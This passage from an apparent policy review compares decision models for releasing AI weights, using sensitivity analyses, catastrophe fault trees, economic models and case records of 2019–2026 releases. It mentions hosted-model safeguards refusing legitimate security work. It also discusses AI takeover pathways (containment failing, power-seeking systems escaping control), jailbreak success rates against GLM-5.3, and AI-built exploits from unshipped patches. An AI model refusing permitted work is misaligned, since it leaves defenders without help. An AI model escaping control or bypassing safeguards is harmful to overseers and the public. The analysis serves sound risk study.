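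Safeguards do well even though sophisticated adversaries can remove them. Compared with minimally restricted weights, safeguards prevent 0.38 units of opportunistic misuse a year. But they also hinder legitimate defenders, which adds 0.08 units of harm a year, and reduce other benefits by 0.06. Minimally restricted weights become the better choice only if opportunistic misuse falls below a quarter of its baseline level.

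### Thirteen inputs at once

Since the inputs are guesses, Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen of them, including the speeds of substitution and deployment, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the effect of safeguards, and the size of the irreversible losses. The combinations come from a Halton sequence, a formula that spreads points evenly through the "box" formed by the ranges of the thirteen inputs.

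Safeguarded open weights came out best most often, at 43.6% of the points. The defender-first window won at 31.3% of them and controlled access at 18.3%, which left 6.8% for publishing with minimal restrictions.

Varying all the inputs together is much better than the common practice of moving one at a time from a central guess. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the weakness of that practice with geometry. Moving one input at a time from the center of a cube reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, so every point tested lies within the sphere that just fits inside the cube. In three dimensions this sphere fills about half the cube. With ten inputs it fills a quarter of 1%, and with thirteen, by the same calculation, only about a hundredth of 1%. Controlled access does best when misuse is severe and substitution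 is slow, and a one-at-a-time test would have missed most of those combinations.

The scan also shows which inputs affect the ranking most. The table compares how often controlled access was best when each input was in the lowest quarter of its range and when it was in the highest.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adversaries' substitution, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
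| Opportunistic misuse under open release | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Size of the other policies' benefit advantage | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Irreversible losses from controlled access itself | 25.8% | 12.7% |

The last row covers dangers such as censorship by the provider, sudden withdrawal of the service, or a breach that affects all its customers at once. The speed of substitution is the model's central idea, but the size of the benefits affects the ranking about twice as much, and the amount of misuse affects it even more. An evaluator who measured precisely how fast adversaries find substitutes could therefore still be very unsure what to recommend.

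Some of the wins are too small to support any advice. The best policy led the next one by a median of 0.227 units, but at 6.9% of the points the lead was under 0.01. The defender-first window won most of these near ties, and they account for 118 of its 642 wins. Without them, its share of wins would fall from 31% to about 26%.

Near ties can also hide a large practical difference. When adversaries find substitutes more than about 2.2 times as fast as defenders, the best window in one region lasts either a few days or almost two years, and both lengths beat immediate release by less than 0.01. Summarizing this whole region as "defender-first window" makes the advice look more definite than it is, because two labs following it could publish nearly two years apart.

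### Why the shares are not probabilities

The 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is a proportion of the box's volume. Commey rejects reading it as the chance that the policy is right, because the shares describe only how the analyst laid out the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that proportions of volume, length and mass all obey the mathematical rules of probability, yet nobody seriously takes them for probabilities. To treat a share of the box as the chance of being right, one would have to believe that every point in the box is equally likely, that the truth lies inside it, and that the model's form is correct.

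Treating every point as equally likely isn't neutral, because the result depends on how the analyst expresses each input. The deployment rate runs from 1 to 4 a year, so the average deployment time runs from three to twelve months. If the points are evenly spread by rate, a third of them have an average time longer than six months. If they are evenly spread by time, two thirds of them do. Both versions use the same limits and no other information, but they would give different shares.

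Anyone who knows something about the inputs should also give some points more weight than others. For a reader convinced that opportunistic misuse lies in the top quarter of its range, the relevant share for controlled access is 38.2%. If the reader is convinced that misuse lies in the bottom quarter, the share is 2.5%. Both figures are still based on spreading the other twelve inputs evenly over their ranges.

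### How the bounds change the result

Commey repeated the test with narrower and wider ranges for all thirteen inputs. Controlled access was best at 7.7% of the points with the narrow ranges, 18.3% with the reference ranges and 32.3% with the wide ranges. Minimally restricted weights were best at 0.5% of the points with the narrow ranges and 10.6% with the wide ones. Safeguarded open weights had the largest share in all three tests, but with the wide ranges they led controlled access by only 33.4% to 32.3%.

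The three boxes differ more in volume than in the width of any single range. Each of the narrow box's thirteen ranges is between 59% and 69% as wide as in the reference box. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.3%, so only about six of the reference box's 2,048 points would fall inside the narrow box. The reference box fills 0.4% of the wide one. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) describes this as a surface effect: with fifty uncertain quantities, 99.5% of evenly spread points lie outside a region 90% as wide as the whole. It also argues that spreading points evenly can give a far too pessimistic picture, because large deviations from the expected values are usually less likely than small ones.

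Widening the ranges therefore replaces nearly the whole set of cases with ones in which several inputs are far from the baseline. The wider ranges allow more opportunistic misuse, larger irreversible losses from open weights and no benefit advantage for release, which probably explains much of the gain for controlled access. An analyst could favor either policy by choosing the bounds, without changing the baseline or making any error. Saltelli and colleagues raise a similar worry about modelers who "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the results fall in a more desirable range, and recommend checking for it when a model informs policy. Commey chose the bounds to illustrate competing mechanisms, not from data, and deserves credit for publishing all three sets of results.

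### What stayed fixed

All the scans use a discount rate of 35% a year, which is high. It makes a loss in three years count for about a third as much as the same loss today. When the baseline is recalculated with a rate below about 22%, the best policy becomes publishing safeguarded open weights immediately. At 20%, that policy scores −1.661, just ahead of a window of a year and a half at −1.667.

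In this model, a more patient decision-maker is more inclined to favor openness, even though the release is irreversible, because the irreversible loss is counted once while the benefits continue forever. If published weights kept causing new losses every year, a more patient decision-maker could favor control instead.

The scans also hold fixed the curvature of harm, at γ = 1.6, and the share of defenders that each policy reaches, at 18% for controlled access, 48% for the window and 100% for open weights. Doubling the curvature, with the other baseline inputs unchanged, shrinks the best window to zero and again makes safeguarded open weights best, at −0.51, ahead of controlled access at −0.93. The window led by only 0.04 at baseline, so it does not take much to reverse that result.

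The model assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although a rival's open release would supply both on the same day. If all the defenders' substitutes came from public releases that adversaries could also use, and the average waits stayed the same, the score for controlled access would improve from −1.46 to −1.35, but controlled access would still rank third. The model also leaves out any help that defensive work gives attackers, such as patches that reveal where the flaws were.

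The baseline also assumes that both sides can use the weights as soon as the lab publishes them. In a separate test, Commey added delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use. Immediate release then beat the defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries. A small utility with no spare computers or staff would find that hard.

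Commey considers the order of the policies' benefits the most consequential structural assumption. The yearly benefit is 0.08 for controlled access, 0.17 during a defender-first window, 0.34 for safeguarded open weights and 0.40 for minimally restricted ones. The scans widen or narrow the gaps between these figures but never change their order, so controlled access never brings more benefit than a defender-first window, in which only selected defenders have the model.

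This order is easy to dispute, because a hosted service open to the public can reach far more people than an early-access program. Controlled access would be the best policy in the baseline if its yearly benefit were above 0.217, about 64% of the figure for safeguarded open weights. In the invented release table at the start, controlled access had 60% of the benefit of open weights, which would put it just behind the window. A lab that counted its subscription revenue as a benefit could easily exceed 64%, and Commey warns that a lab's own ranking of the policies is a poor guide to society's.

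The calculation also makes a less visible assumption that works against controlled access: ordinary defenders get no defensive use from the hosted model and must wait for a substitute, as adversaries do. This assumption fits a service limited to a few approved customers, and partly fits services whose safeguards refuse legitimate security work, which Commey documents in one real incident. It does not fit a service that any utility or software volunteer can sign up for and use to find and fix flaws. If defenders could use the hosted model from the first day, with their reach still at 18% and everything else at its baseline value, controlled access would score −0.95 and beat all three alternatives. None of the scans covers this case, because even the widest range leaves defenders waiting eight months on average.

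## Models of openness, pace and catastrophic risk

Landolt and colleagues, like Commey, judge a release largely by the misuse that follows it. Other researchers have modeled AI decisions with different aims, such as preventing a loss of human control, helping businesses build on AI models, or keeping ahead of a foreign rival. The aim affects which option comes out best, and in some of these models it also changes what is being decided.

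### Diagrams of catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, studied how an AI system far more intelligent than humans might take control and cause a global catastrophe. They joined a fault tree to an influence diagram. In the tree, a catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold:

1. An AI can become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
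2. Someone builds an AI that can start this process.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

The influence diagram adds five interventions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and AI systems that restrain other AI systems. Its objective is to make a catastrophe less likely. The interventions do not include withholding or publishing a finished model.

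Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to the conditions or costs to the interventions. Adding numbers would take a lot of work, since support for safety research alone acts on the tree at 30 points. Their organization, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, says analysts could estimate each intervention's effectiveness if future research supplied the probabilities. Even then, a diagram without costs would support recommending every intervention that lowered the risk at all.

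Their treatment of structural uncertainty is more useful. They did not know whether a catastrophe requires certain safety measures to all fail or just one of them to fail, so they drew a gate labeled "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. Suppose there are two measures, one built in before the AI starts improving itself and one applied while it does, and each independently has a 30% chance of failing. The table shows the chance that the AI ends up with unsafe goals, before and after research halves the first measure's chance of failing.

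| What it takes for goals to be unsafe | Before the research | After the research | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both measures fail | 9% | 4.5% | 4.5 points |
| Either measure fails | 51% | 40.5% | 10.5 points |

The same research is more than twice as valuable if either failure alone is enough to cause a catastrophe than if both are needed. An analyst who used an ordinary AND or OR gate would have assumed one of these cases without evidence.

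The MTAIR project covered many more questions. Manheim (2021) introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* as an attempt to map how the main disputed hypotheses about catastrophic AI risk depend on one another, and to turn the map into software. The map's main outputs are failure modes, which *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes as "points of no return" that would very likely lead to catastrophe. The team hoped these outputs would guide decisions. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), presents an initial version of the software that could accept probability estimates.

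Members of the project later put numbers into a narrower decision model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a diagram of about 150 elements based on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Users estimate the probability of each step in an argument, from the feasibility of AI systems capable of advanced planning to the escape of power-seeking systems from human control, and the software multiplies the estimates. Expert reviewers' answers implied a median risk of 9.15%. Based on a curve fitted to their answers, about a tenth of experts would put the risk above 17% and a twentieth above 27%.

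The team doubted that anyone could defend an expected-utility calculation based on a pooled estimate from such divided experts. The pool also omits a few reviewers who would not accept Carlsmith's breakdown of the problem, because the software could not calculate a figure for them. The spread of estimates therefore shows how much experts disagreed about the numbers but misses some of the disagreement about the structure.

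None of these publications reports a developer, funder or government using either diagram to make a decision. The MTAIR team's example of a model that did influence a decision concerns the decommissioning of oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had disagreed about for decades. With the help of a decision model, 20 of 22 organizations agreed on a plan, which California then wrote into law. Those organizations were comparing specific plans for specific platforms, which probably helped. A company can't use a probability of catastrophe by 2070 to decide whether to publish a model next month. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, likewise finds analyses of AI catastrophe hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

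### The openness trap

Economists have also studied how openness affects competition and the businesses that build on AI models. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which a developer sells access to its AI model and a second company, the deployer, adapts it into a product. After one period, a rival developer offers an alternative. The first developer chooses its fee and how open to be, meaning how much information and tooling it provides and how much modification it permits.

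Openness makes the model cheaper for the deployer to adapt, so the deployer uses it more. But published tools and documentation also make it cheaper to adapt the rival's model later. Experience works the other way, because a deployer that has learned one model's quirks saves money by staying with it. If the two developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when:

k · Q₁ ≥ η₁

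Here Q₁ is how much the deployer used the model in the first period, k is how much each unit of use lowers its later costs, and η₁ is the developer's openness in the first period.

The developer has three strategies. The table uses one of the paper's example sets of values, in which the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5 and openness is at most 1.5. Readers can calculate the ranges from the paper's formulas.

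| Strategy | Strength of learning, k | First fee | First-period openness | Deployer's later choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Switches |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Stays |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Stays |

A developer that expects to lose the deployer as a customer anyway publishes everything and charges a high fee while it can. If learning is somewhat stronger, the developer restricts openness to keep the deployer. If learning is stronger still, it cuts its fee so that the deployer builds up a lot of experience, and can then be fairly open.

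Suppose a law now requires full openness. A developer following the "dominate" strategy can no longer keep the deployer, whatever it charges, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. The openness trap is the case in which the resulting price rise does more harm than the added openness does good. With k at 0.26, the results are:

| | Developer decides | Law requires full openness |
|---|---|---|
| First fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
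| First-period openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First-period use | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| First-period welfare | 29.61 | 16.60 |
| Second-period welfare | 129.13 | 137.55 |
| Total welfare | 158.74 | 154.15 |

The law adds very little openness because the developer was already nearly fully open, but it raises the fee fivefold. Cheaper switching later offsets only part of the loss.

In this example, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the model covers. When k is 0.25, the same law raises total welfare from 145 to 154. Xu and colleagues also show that the trap can disappear if the deployer can carry its experience over to the rival's model. The result therefore depends heavily on whether experience carries over, which researchers could test by measuring how much faster experienced teams adapt a familiar model than an unfamiliar one.

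Welfare in this model is the sum of the companies' profits and the consumers' surplus, so it excludes harm to anyone outside the market. This omission matters most where the law appears most beneficial. With k at 0.22, the developer would choose an openness of only 0.38, and requiring full openness raises welfare from 59 to 154. If the extra openness included releasing the weights of a model that helps attackers, expected harm to outsiders of more than 95 units would outweigh that gain. Varying the fees, costs or strength of learning would never reveal this, because the model does not include attacks that openness makes possible.

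The omission can also make openness look worse than it is. At 0.26, where the law loses 4.6 units, the law would be worthwhile if letting outsiders inspect the model for dangers brought a benefit slightly larger than that loss. Xu and colleagues say that a full evaluation would include safety benefits and compliance costs. It would also have to assess the parts of openness separately, since documentation may help a business switch models without helping an attacker much.

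*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a regulator that decides how open an AI model must be to count as "open-source" and how large a penalty developers of less open models pay. (The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some documentation duties.) A developer then chooses how open to make its model, maximizing revenue and reputation minus costs, knowing that another company will adapt the model.

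The model's initial performance determines when each lever changes the developer's choice. Developers generally keep strong models closed because they can sell them without outside improvements, and open weaker ones so that others will make them more valuable. Suppose a developer would earn 10 from a closed model and 7 from one open enough to qualify. The penalty would have to exceed 3 to change the developer's choice. For a stronger model that would earn 20 closed and 9 open, the penalty would have to exceed 11.

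This model counts safety only as one of the developer's own costs. A regulator that used it only to promote openness would therefore keep raising the penalty until developers opened the strongest AI models too. Those are the models for which the security researchers consider withholding or delaying release. The disagreement doesn't come from a calculation error on either side.

### A hundred thousand deaths, and a larger risk

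The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers both immediate misuse and a later loss of control in an informal cost-benefit argument. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, concerns models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

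Most of this total comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and notes that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. Multiplying 0.1% by 30 million gives 30,000 deaths, so reaching the estimate of 100,000 requires either a chance of about 0.33% or pandemics deadlier than COVID-19 on average. The second is plausible, since a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm in the argument. A commenter on the post calculated that the average share of humanity killed each year by epidemics and pandemics since 1900 would equal about 2.4 million people today, so the estimate would add about 4%.

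In the baseline, nobody publishes the weights of such a model and hosted models have good safeguards, so any available substitute would lower the estimate.

Greenblatt values each life at $1–10 million and puts the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than hosted access would. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, so on these grounds alone, releasing the weights does more harm than good.

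Greenblatt then also considers the risk that far more powerful AI systems later take control from humans. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study and modify capable models, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other causes linked to AI. Greenblatt thinks the resulting reduction in these risks probably outweighs the deaths from misuse.

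The wider objective changes the verdict so easily because a tiny change in the later risks can outweigh the deaths from a release. One fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a release has to lower that expected toll by one part in 16,000, from 20% to about 19.999%. Nobody can measure so small an effect or be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which would probably increase the later risks. An increase of one part in 16,000 would double the expected deaths from the release.

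The verdict also depends on the options and on how capable the model is:

| What the analyst assumes | Greenblatt's view of open release |
|---|---|
| Only misuse deaths and ordinary benefits count | Harmful |
| Later risks count too | Probably beneficial |
| Later risks count, and companies give safety researchers better access | Much smaller benefits |
| Later risks count, and the model speeds up AI progress about 1.5-fold | Probably harmful |

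The third row matters more than the headline number. If private access gives researchers most of what they need, a developer can gain much of the safety benefit without publishing the weights, though private access would do less for public awareness.

Later risks matter even though they are hard to estimate, because a reader who accepts a 30% chance of takeover has good reason to care about them more than anything else in the calculation. But the argument for a net benefit depends on a judgment about the value of outside research, which Greenblatt does not quantify. Greenblatt seems to take this weakness seriously and declines to campaign for or against such releases. Greenblatt favors cheaper protections, such as better screening of synthetic DNA orders and removing virology data before training, which might cut the risk from open weights by a factor of two or three.

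### Choosing how fast to develop

The last two models concern the pace of development, which a company can choose separately from whether to release what it develops. For example, it could slow its training and still publish every AI model it makes.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, analyzed whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for AI progress. The ceiling limits the monthly hazard of catastrophe, which is the rate at which an irreversible loss of human control would occur if it has not happened yet. The deadline requires that no level of AI capability arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The analysis covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms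 top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed.

The main unknown is how productive safety research is. The more the hazard has to fall, the longer the lab needs:

months needed ≥ ln(h/c) / (a · s)

Here h is the final model's hazard without any safety knowledge, c is the hazard ceiling, a is the productivity of safety research, and s is the fastest possible monthly learning when a is 1. In the main scenario, a is 1, h is about 57 times c, and s is 0.236, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling. The usual 18 months plus the permitted delay of 12 give it 30. If a is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, no plan can meet the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

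That minimum leaves no computing power for building better models, so Gan also describes a plan that could work. For the first year, the lab does only safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the scenario's value.

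| Plan | Productivity | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 100% | 2% | 13% |
| The cheapest plan of this kind that keeps both promises | 100% | 8% | 4.1% |

Gan calls the scenario's numbers "judgments, not estimates", so the drop from 75% to 8% is not a forecast. The 75%, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that the model matched the group's judgment that a system of outside risk assessment would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 40%.

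Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the starting risk, a lower starting risk changes how much risk the plan removes for customers, but not the productivity it needs. If the risk at full speed were 25% and every hazard shrank in proportion, the plan would reduce the risk to about 2%, with the same 13% loss of services.

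Other assumptions determine whether the plan works at all. Gan assumes that devoting 20 times the usual share of computing power to safety makes learning 2.74 times as fast. If the extra computing power did not speed up learning, the minimum productivity would rise from 57% to 157% of the scenario's value. With six months of permitted delay instead of 12, the minimum would be 72%. If half of the early safety knowledge became useless as AI grew more capable, the minimum would exceed 100%.

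Slowing down can even be harmful. One rule in Gan's comparison reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer operating dangerous models without learning how to control them.

The rival affects this model only through the fixed deadline, so it cannot speed up, slow down or copy the leader's safety research. Gan also reports the loss of services and the risk on separate scales, so the model can identify plans that keep both promises but cannot determine whether the added safety is worth the loss of services. The ceiling is a weak guarantee, because a lab that stayed exactly at it for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of causing a catastrophe.

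The AI Futures Project has also applied its own model to an actual decision. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the project's estimate that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the project considers that figure slightly too low. The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the company's research continues during the delay, since better methods can then presumably make up for most of the lost time.

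Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. If it kept waiting 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress, the project expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland describes all these waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain.

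These figures measure delay rather than safety. As a rough guide to the safety benefit, Gan's scenario implies that, at its assumed productivity, six extra weeks of ordinary safety research would remove about 11% of all later hazard, while two or three extra days would remove less than 1%. Anthropic's delay could still reduce hazard by more than this if the company used the freed computing power for safety research, or if the extra time prevented a particular security failure, but a model that counts only days of postponed capability leaves out both effects.

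## What actual AI releases reveal about the models' inputs

The formal release models use mostly guessed inputs. Landolt and colleagues took their success rates from a panel of language models, and Commey chose illustrative values for *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Records of real releases might replace some of these guesses, since they include dates, test results and sometimes a count of repaired flaws.

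### Five releases and the reasons for them

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released increasingly large versions over the following months, ending with the largest 264 days after the announcement, by Commey's count. Outside researchers gathered evidence in the meantime. In a survey by Cornell University, readers gave text from the largest version a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest, which was already public. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish, and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because the release was staged, a worrying result at one size could have stopped the release of the next.

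A substitute for GPT-2 appeared in August 2019, about six months after the announcement, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own replica of the largest version. OpenAI withheld the original for another two and a half months, but this made little difference to anyone who could use the replica.

OpenAI's next open-weight language model, gpt-oss, came out in August 2025. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that the company had delayed it in July for more safety testing. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous a determined user could make it. It concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available, then published the weights. A much worse result would presumably have stopped the release, so this test could have changed the choice too.

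However, Petropoulos and colleagues point out that a standard based on comparison with existing models shifts as new models are released. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. If so, withholding gpt-oss might have delayed most of its users by only a few weeks.

Test results can also change the terms of a release without stopping it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies whose tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. A decision model with only "release" and "withhold" as options would have assigned no value to those tests.

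Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why the company wanted defenders to have a head start. The model could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability. The first reason was based on tests, and weaker results would probably have led to an ordinary release. The second was a forecast, and other developers' models soon did gain the ability.

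The Chinese company Z.ai fulfilled it with GLM-5.3. This company also began with a restricted program: Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in mid-August that only selected security partners had access, in controlled environments. The research group Epoch AI dates the model's release to August as well, so the partners' head start seems to have lasted a few weeks at most. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. (They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.)

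GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight rival, arrived about four months after Mythos Preview. The 24-week window that Landolt and colleagues calculated for Mythos Preview would have run until late September, so GLM-5.3 would have appeared before it ended, which their game assumes cannot happen.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in a different order, opening hosted access to the public on July 16, 2026, and publishing the weights eleven days later. Attackers could sign up on the first day too, so this was not a defender-first window. Commey's release history gives the dates but no reason for the gap. According to Aspen Digital, British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest leading models, though stronger than Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2.

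Moonshot had already announced an end-of-July release of the weights while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was still planning its full set of tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the institute would run the tests once the weights were public. Those tests could inform defenders, but they came too late to affect the release.

In their release arguments, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models, and Anthropic, discussing Mythos Preview, judged that a dangerous ability would spread. Neither argument is an expected-value calculation. To make it one, the developer would need to state how likely a serious attack was under each option and how much a month's delay was worth. It could then work out which test results would change its choice and what those tests were worth. If developers make such calculations privately, publishing them would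 let outsiders check the inputs against what happened later.

### What early access achieved

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is the best-documented partner. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes its account. An earlier collaboration using Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as writing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

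The rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is, because Mozilla may also have searched longer or in more of the code. The earlier search had removed some of the easiest flaws to find, which would make the newer model look worse than it is. The count also leaves out how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found, and only repairing those could prevent attacks.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It says progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. This supports treating discovery and repair as separate steps, as Landolt and colleagues do.

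A security fix may be finished before it protects anyone. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A user could lose saved passwords just by opening a malicious web page. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, attackers can learn from a patch only once it ships, which is later than in these experiments.

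Anthropic gave about 150 more organizations access to Mythos Preview in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

This pause doesn't quite match any of the four options at the start. Anthropic is holding back even hosted access, which the release models treat as the cautious choice, until a safeguard is ready. Further tests can change the release date only if the pause lasts until the filters meet a standard, rather than until a chosen date.

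### How far open-weight models trail

The lag between the best closed models and the open-weight models that match them looks like a directly useful input. In July 2026, AISI put this lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in its tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and they lack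 the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

In October, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and some way below Mythos Preview (165). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

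AISI and Epoch AI measure the lag differently, so their figures don't show that it grew between July and October. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, whereas Epoch AI counts back from the present. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag by AISI's method would be four to five months, well within AISI's range.

The lag also varies with the ability being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general ability and for assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates a lag in days from general benchmark scores.

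| Source and date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

An analyst who used the general figure for a decision about cyberattacks could therefore be off by a factor of two.

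### Why the lag is not an attacker's waiting time

One input to Commey's model is the time until a particular group has an *adequate* substitute, by any route. Even with the same series of open releases, that time depends on what the group needs. An attacker who wanted the abilities of Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have waited two months if GLM-5.2 was adequate, and four months if only GLM-5.3 was. An attacker who needed a downloadable model that matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index would still have been waiting in late October.

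Attackers also have routes that don't involve open weights, such as gaining access to a hosted model. AISI lists GPT-5.5, another closed model from April, with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. An attacker who could access GPT-5.5 and bypass its safeguards might hardly have had to wait.

Other attackers wait longer than the lag suggests because they can't use a model as soon as its weights are public. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized processors for Kimi K3, which a small criminal group may not have. Price could be a smaller obstacle. At advertised rates, AISI put the cost of one long attack run at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the operator's labor and the work of finding a target, and V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network as the other models.

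The lag was also measured on past models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model wants to know how long that particular model will remain unmatched, and it may be unusually hard or easy to match.

If an analyst nevertheless used four to seven months as the adversaries' average wait in Commey's formula, the chance that selected defenders deploy protection in time would fall from 72% in the baseline to between 45% and 59%. That is a large change to base on a number that measures something else. Commey also gives defenders and adversaries different waits, and the analyst would have no basis for doing so because the lag is the same for everybody.

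### Six quantities nobody has measured

Commey lists six inputs that have not been measured and calls on developers and others to record details as releases happen, such as who received access, how long protection took and how often providers refused defensive work. The table pairs each input with records that would help measure it.

| Unmeasured quantity | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route | Dates of rival releases, leaks and thefts; providers' evidence of stolen or resold accounts |
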